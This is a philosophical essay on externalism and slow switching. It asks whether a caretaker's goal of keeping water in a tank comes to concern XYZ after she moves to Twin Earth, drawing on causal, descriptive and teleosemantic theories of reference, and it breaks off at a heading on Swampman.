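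Sanford Goldberg tentatively suggests the rule that we interpret the traveler according to where he is now unless there is a special reason not to. One such reason would be that he has only just arrived. Another would be that he intends to report a particular event that in fact took place on Earth, at least if he would reject the Twin Earth reading on learning of the switch. Under Goldberg's rule, the caretaker's goal would eventually be about XYZ, since she isn't reporting anything. But it is a rule for interpreters, and it doesn't explain why the first week should differ from the tenth year.

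### What becomes of the old concept

If the traveler does gain a concept of twater, the usual assumption is that it replaces the concept of water he came with. Peter Ludlow, Sven Bernecker and Anthony Brueckner have all defended externalism on this assumption, and Kraay's *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge* (2002) examines the problems it raises for them. Ludlow holds that a person's surroundings at the time of remembering fix the content of the memory. After the switch, someone who once thought that water is wet would therefore remember having thought that twater is wet, which she never did. Ludlow later granted that some of these memories are literally false but argued that they are useful, since a person who used to believe she could drown in water had better believe she can drown in twater. Brueckner instead counts losing the concept as a kind of forgetting. Kraay thinks it is more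 like a botched lobotomy, after which we would say that the patient's memory had failed, not that she had merely forgotten things.

Kraay prefers the view that the traveler gains a new concept and keeps the old one. Boghossian had already found this version more plausible, and Burge, in *Memory and Self-Knowledge* (1998), said he had meant this from the start and that displacement of the old concept "was never part of" the switching. The simplest reason for the view comes from Gibbons, who says it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give you a concept, but not at all clear how it could take one away. If the traveler remembers how salty the water was when he first swam in the ocean as a child, he is thinking about water, wherever he lives now.

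On this view the traveler's word "water" has become ambiguous without his knowing it, so something has to determine which concept he is using at any moment. Boghossian thought the traveler's location at the time could not determine this by itself, and he saw no other obvious candidate. Gibbons proposes the causal history of the particular thought. Suppose you have two look-alike cousins named Vinnie, one on each side of the family. You have never seen them together and take them for one man. At dinner with your mother's relatives, you remember Vinnie dancing at a wedding and say "Vinnie sure can dance." A week later you say the same thing to your father's relatives, because you remember the other Vinnie dancing at a party. The two memories might feel exactly alike and play the same role in your thinking, yet each remark seems to be about one particular man. If so, two states in one mind can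 be internally alike but differ in content because of their origins. Gibbons admits that many thoughts about "Vinnie" would not be determinately about either cousin. If you believe that Vinnie is a lawyer and your evidence concerns both men, there may be no fact about which one you have in mind.

The traveler's two concepts might also merge into one that applies to both liquids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possibility close to this, in which the concept he gains covers anything that is either water or twater. Merging can affect whether a statement about both liquids is true. Suppose the traveler says "There was water in the lake at home, and there is water in the lake here." This is true if he has a merged concept, but if he has two separate concepts, it is true only if his word changes its meaning halfway through.

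Mulnix reports Sarah Sawyer's doubts about switching cases. Sawyer suggests that the concept might have been broad all along. She argues that if look-alike substances were common, our words for them might be purely descriptive and not tied to any particular kind. Her point is stronger against Burge's traveler, who keeps going back and forth, than against the caretaker, who grew up with one liquid and moves once.

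Finally, the traveler might keep the old concept and gain no new one. The "originalism" that Sainsbury and Tye (2012) defend in *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* seems to imply this. In a passage quoted in Mousavian and Zarepour (2018), *Concept originalism, reference-shift and belief reports*, they tell concepts apart only by their "historical origins", rather than by their semantic or epistemic properties. A traveler who goes on using the concept she acquired on Earth would presumably still have the same concept after fifty years.

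Originalism lets the caretaker keep her concept, but it does not guarantee that her goal keeps its content. What a concept refers to is one of its semantic properties, so on this theory a single concept could refer to water in one decade and to XYZ in another, just as a club founded in 1900 can remain the same club after it changes whom it admits. Guaranteeing that the goal keeps its content would require the further claim that a concept's origin permanently fixes what it refers to, which is very close to the story about chains of speakers that Stubbs finds implausible.

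### A goal is not a memory

These outcomes determine which liquid in the tank would fulfil the caretaker's goal. If a concept of twater has replaced her concept of water, only XYZ will do. If the two have merged, either liquid will do. If she has kept both, the result depends on which of them her goal contains. Gibbons's view of stored beliefs suggests an answer. He holds that moving to Twin Earth does not change the content of a person's stored beliefs, because the causal history of a stored state determines its content. The caretaker formed her goal on Earth and has had it ever since. If goals are like memories in this respect, hers is still about water, even after she has picked up a concept of twater from the taps.

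There is a reason to doubt that goals and memories are alike, though it goes beyond what these writers say, since they argue almost entirely from beliefs and memories. A memory of a childhood swim can stay about water without causing any conflict. A goal, like the twin's desire for a drink, has to fit the beliefs it combines with to produce action. Suppose that after some years the caretaker has concepts of both water and twater. If she believes that twater comes out of the tap while her stored goal is still about water, her belief and her goal do not fit, yet she turns on the tap every day.

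A defender of two concepts can reply that the caretaker mistakes the two liquids for one, as you mistake the Vinnies for one man, and switches from one concept to the other without noticing. This is coherent, but it oddly implies that her reasoning was valid in her first week, when her belief about the tap was false, and is fallacious after ten years of experience with the local liquid, when her belief is true. If her goal contained a merged concept, or a new one that had replaced the old, her reasoning would be valid. So the case for keeping two concepts is weaker for goals than for memories.

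### Waiting without learning

Oscar changes a good deal while he waits. He makes friends, forms memories of new lakes, and forgets some of the baths he took as a child. Writers on slow switching do not separate these changes from the passing of time in a new place, so the arguments that follow go beyond their work.

We can remove the effect of these inner changes by letting the caretaker form memories and comparing her with her duplicate on Earth. She learns and forgets as Oscar does, so every reason to think his concepts change applies to her too. After ten years, most of the specimens she remembers are XYZ, while all of her duplicate's are water. On Heal's account, they now have different standards for what counts as "water" and want different things in their tanks, although nothing inside them differs. Still, the caretaker's goal could not have changed this way if she had formed no memories.

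In the strict version of the case, none of her new memories lasts the night. On the evening of her first day on Twin Earth, she could explain "water" by citing the same mixture of samples as Heal's traveler, many remembered from Earth and a few handled that day. On the evening of her three-thousandth day, she would cite the same kind of mixture in the same proportions. The switch that Heal describes never gets past its first day, because she never remembers a Twin Earth sample the next day.

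Gibbons remarks that contact cannot take a concept away. The most natural reply is that an ordinary emigrant might lose the concept of water by forgetting all the samples that once set the standard for it. The strict version also rules out this reply, because the caretaker forgets nothing that she knew when she arrived.

Gibbons's own principle gives the same result if we think of a stored goal as like an inscription. XYZ that has no effect on the goal is not part of its causal history, however much of it the caretaker carries. But a goal can also stay the same because something maintains it. Suppose the caretaker's goal would fade unless the sight of a full tank renewed it each day. Then after some years XYZ is partly responsible for her still having the goal, and the goal's causal history includes both liquids, though the goal has not changed internally. Whether people's goals need this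 kind of renewal is a question for psychologists. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both sides of the dispute over memory have overlooked what scientists know about memory.

The argument from new habits is stronger than it may seem. Oscar's habit of saying "water" in the presence of XYZ is new only because the liquid is new. He always said "water" at sinks and lakes, and his nerves and muscles still do the same thing. The caretaker therefore needs no inner change to have this habit, but for the same reason she has it from the first day. If having the habit were enough to change her goal, the goal would change on arrival. Ludlow's claim that present surroundings fix content has the same problem, because it requires no inner change but doesn't explain why the goal would take time to change.

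That leaves what the caretaker does and undergoes on Twin Earth, whether or not it changes her. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, lists two ways a speaker can, on Burge's view, come to express a concept with a word: by deferring to experts, and by perceiving things of the relevant kind and applying the word to them. The strict caretaker can do both every day, but she wakes each morning with no trace of having done so. If her goal changes only some time after she arrives, its content must depend on something that builds up outside her, such as the amount of XYZ she has handled or the years she has lived among people who call it "water."

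## Causal contact: when a new source outweighs the old one

If years on Twin Earth can change what the caretaker wants, the likeliest cause is her contact with XYZ. Every day she runs it from the tap, looks at it and pours it into the tank. On one family of theories, a word or concept refers to whatever its users have had the right kind of causal contact with, so a new source of contact could replace an old one as the referent. Philosophers first worked out how this might happen by considering the name of an island.

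### Madagascar

"Madagascar," or some earlier form of the word, once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it, misunderstood it, and passed it on to Europeans as the name of an island. Gareth Evans used the story in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) against Kripke's picture, on which a chain of speakers connects a name with its original bearer. Noonan emphasizes in *The Problem of Reference Change* that nobody in the chain meant to change the reference. Polo intended to follow local usage and later speakers intended to follow his, so the chain leads back to the mainland, even though "Madagascar" now names the island.

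The real history is more complicated. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar Revisited*, dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after Polo, who never saw the island. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, uses a simplified version in which the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias is blown off course around 1500, finds a large island and calls it "Madagascar" because his map shows an island by that name. (The real Dias called it Saint Lawrence.) Evans also invented a simpler case, in which two mothers name their newborn babies and then someone swaps the babies by mistake. Everyone calls one of the boys "Jack" for the rest of his life, although the mother who chose that name gave it to the other baby.

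Kripke thought a repeated mistake could explain such shifts. Suppose two people see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones, and say "Jones is raking the leaves." The name still refers to Jones, but in another sense they are talking about Smith. Kripke suggested that if the members of a whole community habitually made the same mistake, their intention to talk about the man in front of them could override their intention to follow earlier usage. He admitted that this was vague, and he didn't say how habitual the mistake must be.

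### The dominant source

Evans complained that Kripke treated the ability to refer as a "magic trick" that nobody can lose once they have learned it. Suppose you join a pub conversation about "Louis", meaning Louis XIII of France. That evening, your word "Louis" refers to the king. Years later you have forgotten the conversation and associate the name with a basketball player. Evans denies that you are still talking about the king merely because a causal chain leads back to the pub. He thought that whatever gives a word its meaning must also preserve it, and must keep operating for as long as people use the word.

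His own theory still requires a causal connection, but a different one. *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, explains that the connection that matters is between a thing and the body of information that speakers now associate with its name. The name refers to the *dominant source* of that information. The source must have caused people to have the information, but it need not fit the information especially well.

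Evans illustrates dominance with two stories about Napoleon. In one, an impostor replaces an unknown army officer called Napoleon and goes on to conquer much of Europe. Evans holds that "Napoleon" is then our name for the impostor, because most of our information comes from him. In the other, an impostor replaces the famous emperor late in his career. Here Evans holds that the name still refers to the original man, so Napoleon didn't fight at Waterloo. We might have the same history books and beliefs in both stories, so this is another example of content that depends on something outside us.

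In another of Evans's examples, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Decades later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the older villagers wrongly take him for Turnip. Younger villagers pick up the name from them. After the older villagers die, "Turnip" may become a name for the hermit if he is the dominant source of what the survivors associate with it. But if the older villagers passed on enough stories about the youth, and those stories mattered to the younger ones, it remains the youth's name.

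The same could happen to "water" in the caretaker's mind. After years of using new taps and lakes, she might have gotten most of her information about what she calls "water" from XYZ. Her duplicate on Earth would still have gotten all of hers from H2O, so the two would want different things when they wanted "water".

However, the Turnip story supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The name changes its reference because a new generation replaces the people who knew the youth. The older villagers still use "Turnip" for the youth even while they mistake the hermit for him, and they would say so if they learned the truth. The caretaker resembles an older villager, since she knew water herself. A change within one lifetime requires Evans's further claim that persistent misidentification can make a body of information mainly about something new.

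According to Evans, we can tell which source is dominant by how the people who use the name would react to learning the facts. If someone told the caretaker everything, she might say "So there hasn't been any water in my tank for years," or she might say "So the stuff I grew up with wasn't what I now call water." Noonan objects that this test removes the difference between Evans's theory and a theory on which names refer by description, as long as the descriptions can mention causes. The descriptions that matter most to a speaker would also govern her reaction, so the two theories could never give different answers.

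Even if Noonan is right, the caretaker's goal could change while she stayed the same. Suppose she has always been disposed to call "water" whatever most of her experience with the word came from. This internal disposition can stay the same while what it picks out changes, because that depends on where her experience came from.

### Many groundings

Michael Devitt added repeated contact to Kripke's causal theory. *Reflections on Naming and Necessity* (Devitt 2021) defines a *grounding* as the causal link between a person and an object when the person's perception is focused on the object. A naming ceremony normally includes a grounding, and so does any later occasion when someone sees the object and uses its name. Devitt's example in *Designation* (1981) was Nana, who takes part in the history of her own name long after her naming ceremony. He says that the network of uses is "multiply grounded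 in her" (quoted in Bianchi 2020, *Reference and Causal Chains*).

This explains the case of the swapped babies. The mother's naming ceremony grounded "Jack" in one baby, but decades of encounters have grounded it in the man who now answers to it. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt (2025) still holds that reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes.

For words like "gold," speakers have contact with samples, and the word applies to everything with the same internal structure as those samples. The caretaker therefore grounds "water" in XYZ each time she watches it run into the tank and thinks "water." This doesn't change what her word refers to on the first day, when nearly all its groundings are in H2O. Devitt would compare her to the people who mistake Smith for Jones. According to Bianchi, Devitt holds that those speakers partly refer to each man, although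 "Jones" is conventionally the name of only one. The caretaker's first remark about the "water" in her new sink would likewise partly refer to each liquid, even though her word still meant H2O.

A further difficulty is that a sample belongs to many kinds at once, which Devitt (1998), in *Reference*, calls the "qua-problem." A horse is also a mammal and may be someone's pet or investment, so seeing horses does not by itself explain why "horse" applies to horses rather than to all mammals. Similarly, every glass the caretaker drank on Earth was both H2O and a clear, drinkable liquid. If her contacts grounded "water" in the broader kind, the word has applied to XYZ all along, and her contacts on Twin Earth don't compete with the earlier ones. They compete only if something makes chemical composition the relevant similarity, as Putnam thought speakers' intentions do.

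### How much contact is enough?

Suppose they do compete. Say the caretaker has 100 contacts a year with H2O for ten years, then moves and has 100 a year with XYZ. Suppose also that her word refers to whichever liquid has the greater total weight of contacts.

If all contacts have the same weight, H2O starts with a lead of 1,000, and XYZ draws level after ten years. But perhaps recent contacts matter more. Suppose that the weight of a contact halves every two years, so that one which happened $a$ years ago has weight $2^{-a/2}$. After $t$ years on Twin Earth, the two totals are

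$$W_{\text{XYZ}} = 100\int_0^t 2^{-a/2}\,da, \qquad W_{\text{H2O}} = 100\int_t^{t+10} 2^{-a/2}\,da.$$

The old and new sources have equal weight when $2^{-t/2} = 32/63$, which gives $t \approx 1.95$ years. So halving the weight of a contact every two years cuts the wait from ten years to just under two.

The discount also makes her earlier life matter much less. If she had lived on Earth for fifty years, XYZ would need fifty years to match H2O under equal weighting, but still slightly less than two years with the discount.

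Even if XYZ had as much weight as H2O, "water" might still not refer to XYZ. Suppose a liquid must account for 90 percent of the total weight before "water" definitely refers to it. The following table shows how long the caretaker would have to be on Twin Earth to reach each stage.

| Stage | Equal weights | Weight halves every two years |
|---|---|---|
| H2O's share falls to 90 percent | 13 months | 3½ months |
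| The two liquids draw level | 10 years | just under 2 years |
| XYZ's share reaches 90 percent | 90 years | 6½ years |

With equal weights, the caretaker will probably die before her goal is definitely about XYZ. Neither Evans nor Devitt says which column to use, whether 90 percent is the right threshold, or what to count. An hour spent watching the tank fill could be one contact or hundreds. Evans's appeal to people's reactions comes closest to a method of weighting, but two caretakers with identical histories might react differently to the news, and many people would have no settled reaction.

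Michaelson describes both theories as voting schemes. Devitt's has to give less weight to old uses and presumably more to uses based on perception, and Michaelson points out that the causal theory was attractive partly because it avoided such schemes. If old uses count only slightly less, Dias's crew could live on the island for months while saying false and irrelevant things about the African mainland, but if they count much less, what names refer to becomes unstable.

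On Michaelson's alternative, which he calls Futurism, later events help determine what a speaker was doing when they used a name. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on "Heebie Jeebies" counts as the first scat music only because of what other musicians did afterwards. Similarly, Dias's first use of "Madagascar" for the island began a new practice because people went on using the name that way, and it would have been just a mistake if they hadn't.

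Futurism avoids counting old contacts against new ones, but part of the problem remains. Michaelson imagines a hermit, Olop, who is moved overnight from Madagascar to a duplicate island on Twin Earth. Futurism seems to imply that Olop talks about the new island from his first morning there, whereas most philosophers think this would take a long time. Michaelson's preferred reply is that Olop takes part in an old practice and a new one at the same time. We can say what "Madagascar" refers to relative to either practice, but it is hard to say what it refers to without qualification until the old practice dies out or Olop's connection to it weakens by some amount that Michaelson doesn't specify.

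Futurism has an odd consequence for goals. If the caretaker's first morning on Twin Earth counts as the start of a new practice only because she stays, then what she wants that morning depends partly on whether someone moves her back the following week.

### When no fact selects one liquid

Between the first stage in the table and the last, there may be no fact about which liquid the caretaker's goal concerns. Michaelson notes that Devitt's own theory includes such a period before a change of reference is complete. If no particular weighting is correct, it is hard to see what would make XYZ take over on one exact day and not the next, even if nobody could discover which day it was.

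Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, developed a way to reason about words in this condition. His example is the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. In relativity theory, two quantities have a claim to the name. *Rest mass* is the same for every observer. *Relativistic mass* increases with speed:

$$m_{\text{rel}} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

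An airliner's relativistic mass and rest mass differ by less than one part in a trillion, but at 87 percent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about double rest mass. Newtonians believed both that momentum equals mass times velocity and that a body's mass is the same for every observer. The first belief is true of relativistic mass and the second of rest mass. Because each quantity fits only one of these central beliefs, Field argued that there is no fact about which of them Newton meant, and that "mass" *partially denoted* both.

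Sentences containing "mass" can still be true or false. We interpret the word first as rest mass throughout the sentence, then as relativistic mass throughout. The sentence is true if it is true on both interpretations, and false if it is false on both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true. "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is neither true nor false, because it is true only for rest mass. The claim that momentum is mass times velocity *and* mass is the same for every observer is false because each interpretation makes one half false, even though neither half is false on its own.

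We can extend this to the caretaker's goal by replacing truth with satisfaction. Suppose that "water" in her thoughts partially denotes H2O and XYZ. Her goal, "keep some water in the tank," then works as follows:

- If the tank contains both liquids, the goal is satisfied, because there is some water in it on either interpretation.
- If the tank contains neither, the goal is not satisfied.
- If the tank contains only one of them, it is indeterminate whether the goal is satisfied.

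This differs from having a merged concept, which would let either liquid alone satisfy the goal. It also has strange results. The tank arrived full of H2O, and if the caretaker only tops it up from the tap, some of that H2O may remain for years. As long as it does, her goal is satisfied on both interpretations. If the tank leaks dry and she refills it, there is no longer a fact about whether she has succeeded, although the tank looks the same as before.

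If she instead wanted to keep *nothing but* water in the tank, one of these results would reverse, because a mixture would fail on both interpretations. So a goal with indeterminate content can still definitely succeed or fail, and which liquids give a definite result depends on the rest of the goal.

Partial denotation also avoids a problem with positing two separate concepts, where the caretaker reasons fallaciously by combining a belief about twater with a goal about water. On Field's approach, we interpret "water" the same way in the belief and the goal, so on each interpretation both concern the same liquid and her reasoning is valid. This gives someone who expects an intermediate period a reason to describe it in Field's way.

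### Contact that leaves no trace

In the weighting example, a contact counts even if the caretaker has forgotten it. In the strict version of the case, each day's contact with XYZ leaves no trace in her by the next morning, so her goal can change only if such contacts still count.

On Evans's theory, it seems they don't. XYZ cannot be the dominant source of the caretaker's information if she has kept no information from it. As with the remembered samples in Heal's account, XYZ never contributes more than a single day's worth.

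Devitt's theory gives a similar answer for a different reason. He holds that what a speaker refers to with a name depends on the history of the *ability* that causes her to use it. This ability, he says, involves an entry in her "mental lexicon" that is grounded in the object. If yesterday's XYZ did nothing to produce or sustain the caretaker's present ability to think about water, it isn't part of that ability's history, however much of it she handled.

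Bare contact with XYZ seems too little to change what the caretaker wants, though someone who rejects both theories could say it is enough. Past events can make something true of a person who has forgotten them, as when a sailor holds the record for most nights at sea without remembering any. But suppose a second caretaker makes the same journey, spends ten years frozen, and wakes in the same state as the first. The first has filled the tank thousands of times, with no lasting effect on her, while the second has never touched XYZ. If they now want different things, the difference comes from events that contributed nothing to either woman's thoughts. Evans's complaint about the pub conversation also applies here. If a forgotten conversation can't keep a name attached to a king, it is hard to see how forgotten contact with XYZ could attach "water" to it.

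But a contact can have a lasting effect without leaving the caretaker any different. For example, seeing a full tank would have such an effect if it renewed a goal that was otherwise fading. Seeing XYZ each day might likewise renew her ability to think about water, and XYZ could then become a large part of that ability's causal history.

Such renewal might supply the missing weights. If half of the ability's strength would fade in two years without contact, then after two years on Twin Earth half of its strength would come from XYZ. The caretaker's psychology would then determine the discount, so we would not have to choose a number. Neither Evans nor Devitt proposes this, and it would still not tell us what share XYZ needs before the reference changes.

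Evans and Devitt would probably disagree about whether renewal matters. A mason who recuts the worn letters on a gravestone helps to preserve the inscription, but he is not the source of what it says. Similarly, XYZ might preserve the caretaker's information about water without being its source, and on Evans's theory her goal would then still be about H2O. Devitt has more reason to count the renewals, because each time XYZ is the focus of her perception and strengthens the ability she will use tomorrow. In a passage Bianchi quotes, Devitt says the links in the causal chains behind a name include occasions that reinforce an ability as well as those that pass it on, though he has conversations in mind there.

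Futurism gives a different result. Michaelson says that people have a practice of using a name for an object once they routinely use the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions on it. The caretaker can do this with XYZ every day without remembering that she has done it before. But her connection to the old practice never weakens, because she wakes each morning with her memories of Earth intact. If we extend Michaelson's account from names to her concept of water, she takes part in both practices for the rest of her life. Her goal never becomes about XYZ alone, and under Field's rule a tank filled only from the local tap never definitely satisfies it.

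## Function and selection: devices and organisms moved to a new setting

On her first morning on Twin Earth, the caretaker looks at some XYZ and thinks "water." Most externalists say that she is making a mistake, so a theory of content has to allow for that mistake. The simplest causal theory can't, because on that theory a type of mental state represents whatever causes it. If XYZ makes her think "water," then "water" covers XYZ and she is right.

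The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the *disjunction problem*, Jerry Fodor's term. Suppose you glimpse some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. Cats have often caused you to think "cat," and this time paper did. On the simple theory, your thought represents cats *or* crumpled paper, so it was true. The theory would make every other mistake true in the same way, by including its cause in what the thought represents. Thoughts about absent things raise the same problem. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog reminds you of your childhood cat, the theory implies that your concept of a cat also applies to talk about dogs.

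Robert Cummins uses mice and shrews in *Covariance II* to explain Fodor's solution, *asymmetric dependence*. Both animals make a person who can't tell them apart think "mouse," but shrews do this only because mice do. If mice stopped causing the thought, shrews would stop too, whereas if she learned to recognize shrews, mice would still cause it. The thought is therefore about mice.

Fodor's solution relies on laws that hold now, so the person's history doesn't matter, but most rival theories depend on that history. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater compares Fodor's theory with the historical theory Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s and argues that neither achieves what its author hoped.

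### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping is its function, because only pumping helped our ancestors survive and so helps to explain why we have hearts. On this *etiological* theory, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favor them. A part can therefore have a function it cannot perform, as when a damaged pineal gland secretes no melatonin but still has the function of secreting it.

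*Teleosemantics* uses functions of this kind to explain content. Roughly, a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, or what has to be present for it to perform its function, even if something else causes it. Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first such theories in 1984, distinguishes the system that produces a signal from the *consumer*, the system that uses it. David Papineau illustrates the distinction in *Teleosemantics* with vervet monkeys, who run into the trees when another monkey gives the leopard call. The call represents the circumstance in which running into the trees would help them survive.

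The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Its eyes produce a signal that its prey-catching system uses, and in the past this helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal represents food, even when a speck of dirt sets it off. Food did not have to be there most of the time, only often enough to explain why frogs still have the system.

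Dretske starts with what a state *indicates*. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels started ringing them too, the bell would no longer indicate a visitor, even though the bell itself hadn't changed. Dretske says that to represent something, a state must have the *function* of indicating it, and that a state can keep this function even after it stops indicating that thing. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he is especially interested in functions that come from learning. Because an animal's inner state indicates something, learning recruits that state to cause a movement. From then on, the state has the function of indicating that thing, and so represents it.

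Papineau's own theory begins with desires. A desire is satisfied by the effect that past selection favored it for producing. The desire for food, for instance, is satisfied by having food. The theory has difficulty with new desires, which people keep having and which selection cannot have favored. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns, which probably nobody has ever had. Evolution presumably never favored a desire to keep some water in a tank, either. The usual remedy is to assign functions to concepts and build the content of a new desire out of them. What the caretaker wants then depends on what gave her concept of water its function.

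### The coin detector in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a coin detector from an American soft-drink machine, which Dennett calls a "two-bitser." A quarter puts the detector into a state he labels Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug sometimes puts the detector into state Q too, which is an error.

Now someone installs the detector in Panama, which Dennett calls "the poor man's Twin Earth." The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design but the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter, so it also puts the detector into state Q. The detector works as it always did, but in Panama it is supposed to accept quarter-balboas, and a US quarter counts as a slug.

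Dennett holds that only the intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the device make it a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs. This raises the question of exactly when its function changes after it is moved to Panama. If the original design determines the function, accepting any balboa is a mistake, but if present use determines it, accepting even the first balboa is correct.

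If recent selection determines the function, the answer depends on how the detector got to Panama. Suppose the owner of the drinks machine tried several American detectors and kept this one because it accepts balboas. Then she has selected it for that purpose, and accepting the first customer's balboa is not a mistake. If the detector instead came in a misdirected shipment, it has no such history until the owner notices that it works and decides to leave it in place. Her decision could change the function of state Q without physically changing the detector.

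### Bacteria in the wrong hemisphere

A wild organism has no owner to make such a decision. Magnetotactic bacteria contain chains of magnetic crystals, or *magnetosomes*, that align them with the Earth's magnetic field as they swim. In the Northern Hemisphere the field slopes downward to the north, so bacteria that swim north also swim down, away from water with too much oxygen for them. Southern bacteria typically get the same result by swimming south. A northern bacterium released in a southern sea would therefore swim toward the surface.

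In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske concluded that a bacterium misled in this way, for instance by a bar magnet, is not a clear case of natural misrepresentation. The magnetosomes misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they are working perfectly and the bacterium is unlucky. Appealing to selection doesn't easily settle which function they have, because the magnetosomes helped bacteria find low oxygen *by* responding to the field.

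Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can always learn another way to recognize the same thing has no fixed list of intermediate signals that its state might represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is complete after all. By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content, only for its content to explain behavior. Millikan thinks the case of the bacteria can be explained without requiring learning. The mechanisms that use the magnetosomes do their job only if the magnetosomes point toward less oxygen, so on her theory they represent the direction of less oxygen.

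Many magnetic bacteria also sense oxygen directly, though the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the magnet as their only way of finding low oxygen. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, grew one species in magnetic fields imitating those of the Northern or Southern Hemisphere. After about ten generations, most cells swam in the direction that suited the field. When placed in thin glass tubes, the cells gathered in a band at their preferred oxygen level. Bands of cells suited to the field in the tube were up to four times as bright as bands of cells suited to the opposite field.

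A mutant strain with no magnetosomes formed bands about as well as the well-suited cells and clearly better than the ill-suited ones, so in these tubes a magnet suited to the wrong hemisphere was worse than no magnet. The result may not hold for every species or in mud. Mao, Egli and colleagues (2014), in *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, reversed the magnets inside living bacteria with a pulse lasting about 50 microseconds, too short for the cells to turn around. They found that some kinds could travel through lake sediment using chemical cues alone and others could not.

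Some bacteria swim the "wrong" way even at home. In *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere*, Sheri Simmons and two colleagues (2006) reported a dense population of them in a Massachusetts pond. Over 90 percent of the cells of one type, nicknamed the barbell, swam south in the standard laboratory test, and they lived alongside bacteria that swam north. If swimming south took the barbells up toward oxygen, it is hard to see how they could thrive. Simmons and her colleagues suggest that bacteria may behave differently in the pond than in a drop of water exposed to air. On a theory based on selection, what a magnet is for depends on what it did for the bacterium's ancestors. We can't tell that from the hemisphere the bacterium lives in, and nobody knows it for the barbell.

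### Old selection, recent selection and present use

A penguin's flippers evolved from wings that natural selection favored for flight, but their function now is not flying. To allow for such cases, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Selection can continue even after every member of a species has a trait, by removing harmful mutations.

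All the ancestors of the northern bacterium released in a southern sea lived in the north. So whether function depends on old or recent selection, its magnetosomes still have the function they had there, and they fail to perform it. If function depends on present use instead, the magnetosomes have no function in the south that they could fail to perform, because they do nothing useful for the bacterium there.

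Over a longer time, the population changes. Weigel and Pfeiffer cite experiments in which researchers kept mud samples in a reversed magnetic field, and after several weeks most of the bacteria swam the other way. One suggestion is that every population contains a few cells with the opposite polarity, whose descendants take over when the field reverses. Biologists don't yet know how polarity passes from one generation to the next, but if this suggestion is right, recent selection soon favors the magnets that lead south.

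But no single bacterium has acquired a new content. On Millikan's theory, a magnet represents the direction of less oxygen in both populations, and only the magnetic direction that goes with it has changed. Natural selection changed the population by replacing its members, and it can't change a single person like the caretaker that way. Selection can change the content of one person's goal only if it works within her lifetime, as learning does.

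### Whether history settles the function

Dennett says that "precisely the same morals" apply to people as to the coin detector. He thinks we are survival machines that evolution designed, and that our thoughts, like the detector's state Q, get their meaning from functional interpretation. Sometimes the right interpretation is obvious, but when the evidence supports more than one equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about which is correct.

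Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug," for an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have encountered is methane. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it "glug," are they making a mistake? Methane is a natural kind, but so is the wider class of gaseous hydrocarbons, which includes acetylene. The tribe know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behavior favors one reading over the other. If someone taught them the difference, they would have to start meaning one or the other, but Dennett denies that they meant either one before. He thinks Putnam and Burge both assume there must be an answer in such cases.

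Fodor objected that if every small, dark, moving thing in a frog's pond is a fly, snapping at flies is exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Defenders of historical theories of function reply that selection can favor one property over another even when the two always occur together. For example, natural selection favored hearts for pumping and not for thumping, although every heart did both, because only the pumping caused hearts to spread.

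This reply succeeds against Fodor's example but leaves a harder case. Karen Neander describes a gene that changes an antelope's hemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope climb to richer pasture, which improves its health. Each of these effects helped the gene to spread, so each could count as its function. Similarly, the frog's visual system was useful both because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because this got the frog fed. Millikan emphasizes the food, since the consumer needs it. Neander emphasizes the visible features, since nothing in the frog's visual system can respond to nutritional value. They could agree on every detail of the frog's evolution and still disagree about what the signal represents. Dennett could fairly cite this disagreement in his favor.

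Paul Pietroski imagines color-blind creatures called the kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause, and they enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the inner state therefore represents the absence of snorf, and the kimu have no desire to see red. Millikan accepts this consequence, even though the kimu would eagerly run toward a red flag planted among the snorf. Most people would say that the kimu wanted to see red, and that wanting it used to be good for them.

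The caretaker's goal may also have had a benefit she never had in mind. If keeping water in the tank mattered only because it kept some fish alive, and XYZ keeps them alive too, a theory based on benefits has some reason to count XYZ as a success from the start. But it would be odd to conclude that she never wanted water.

### Swampman

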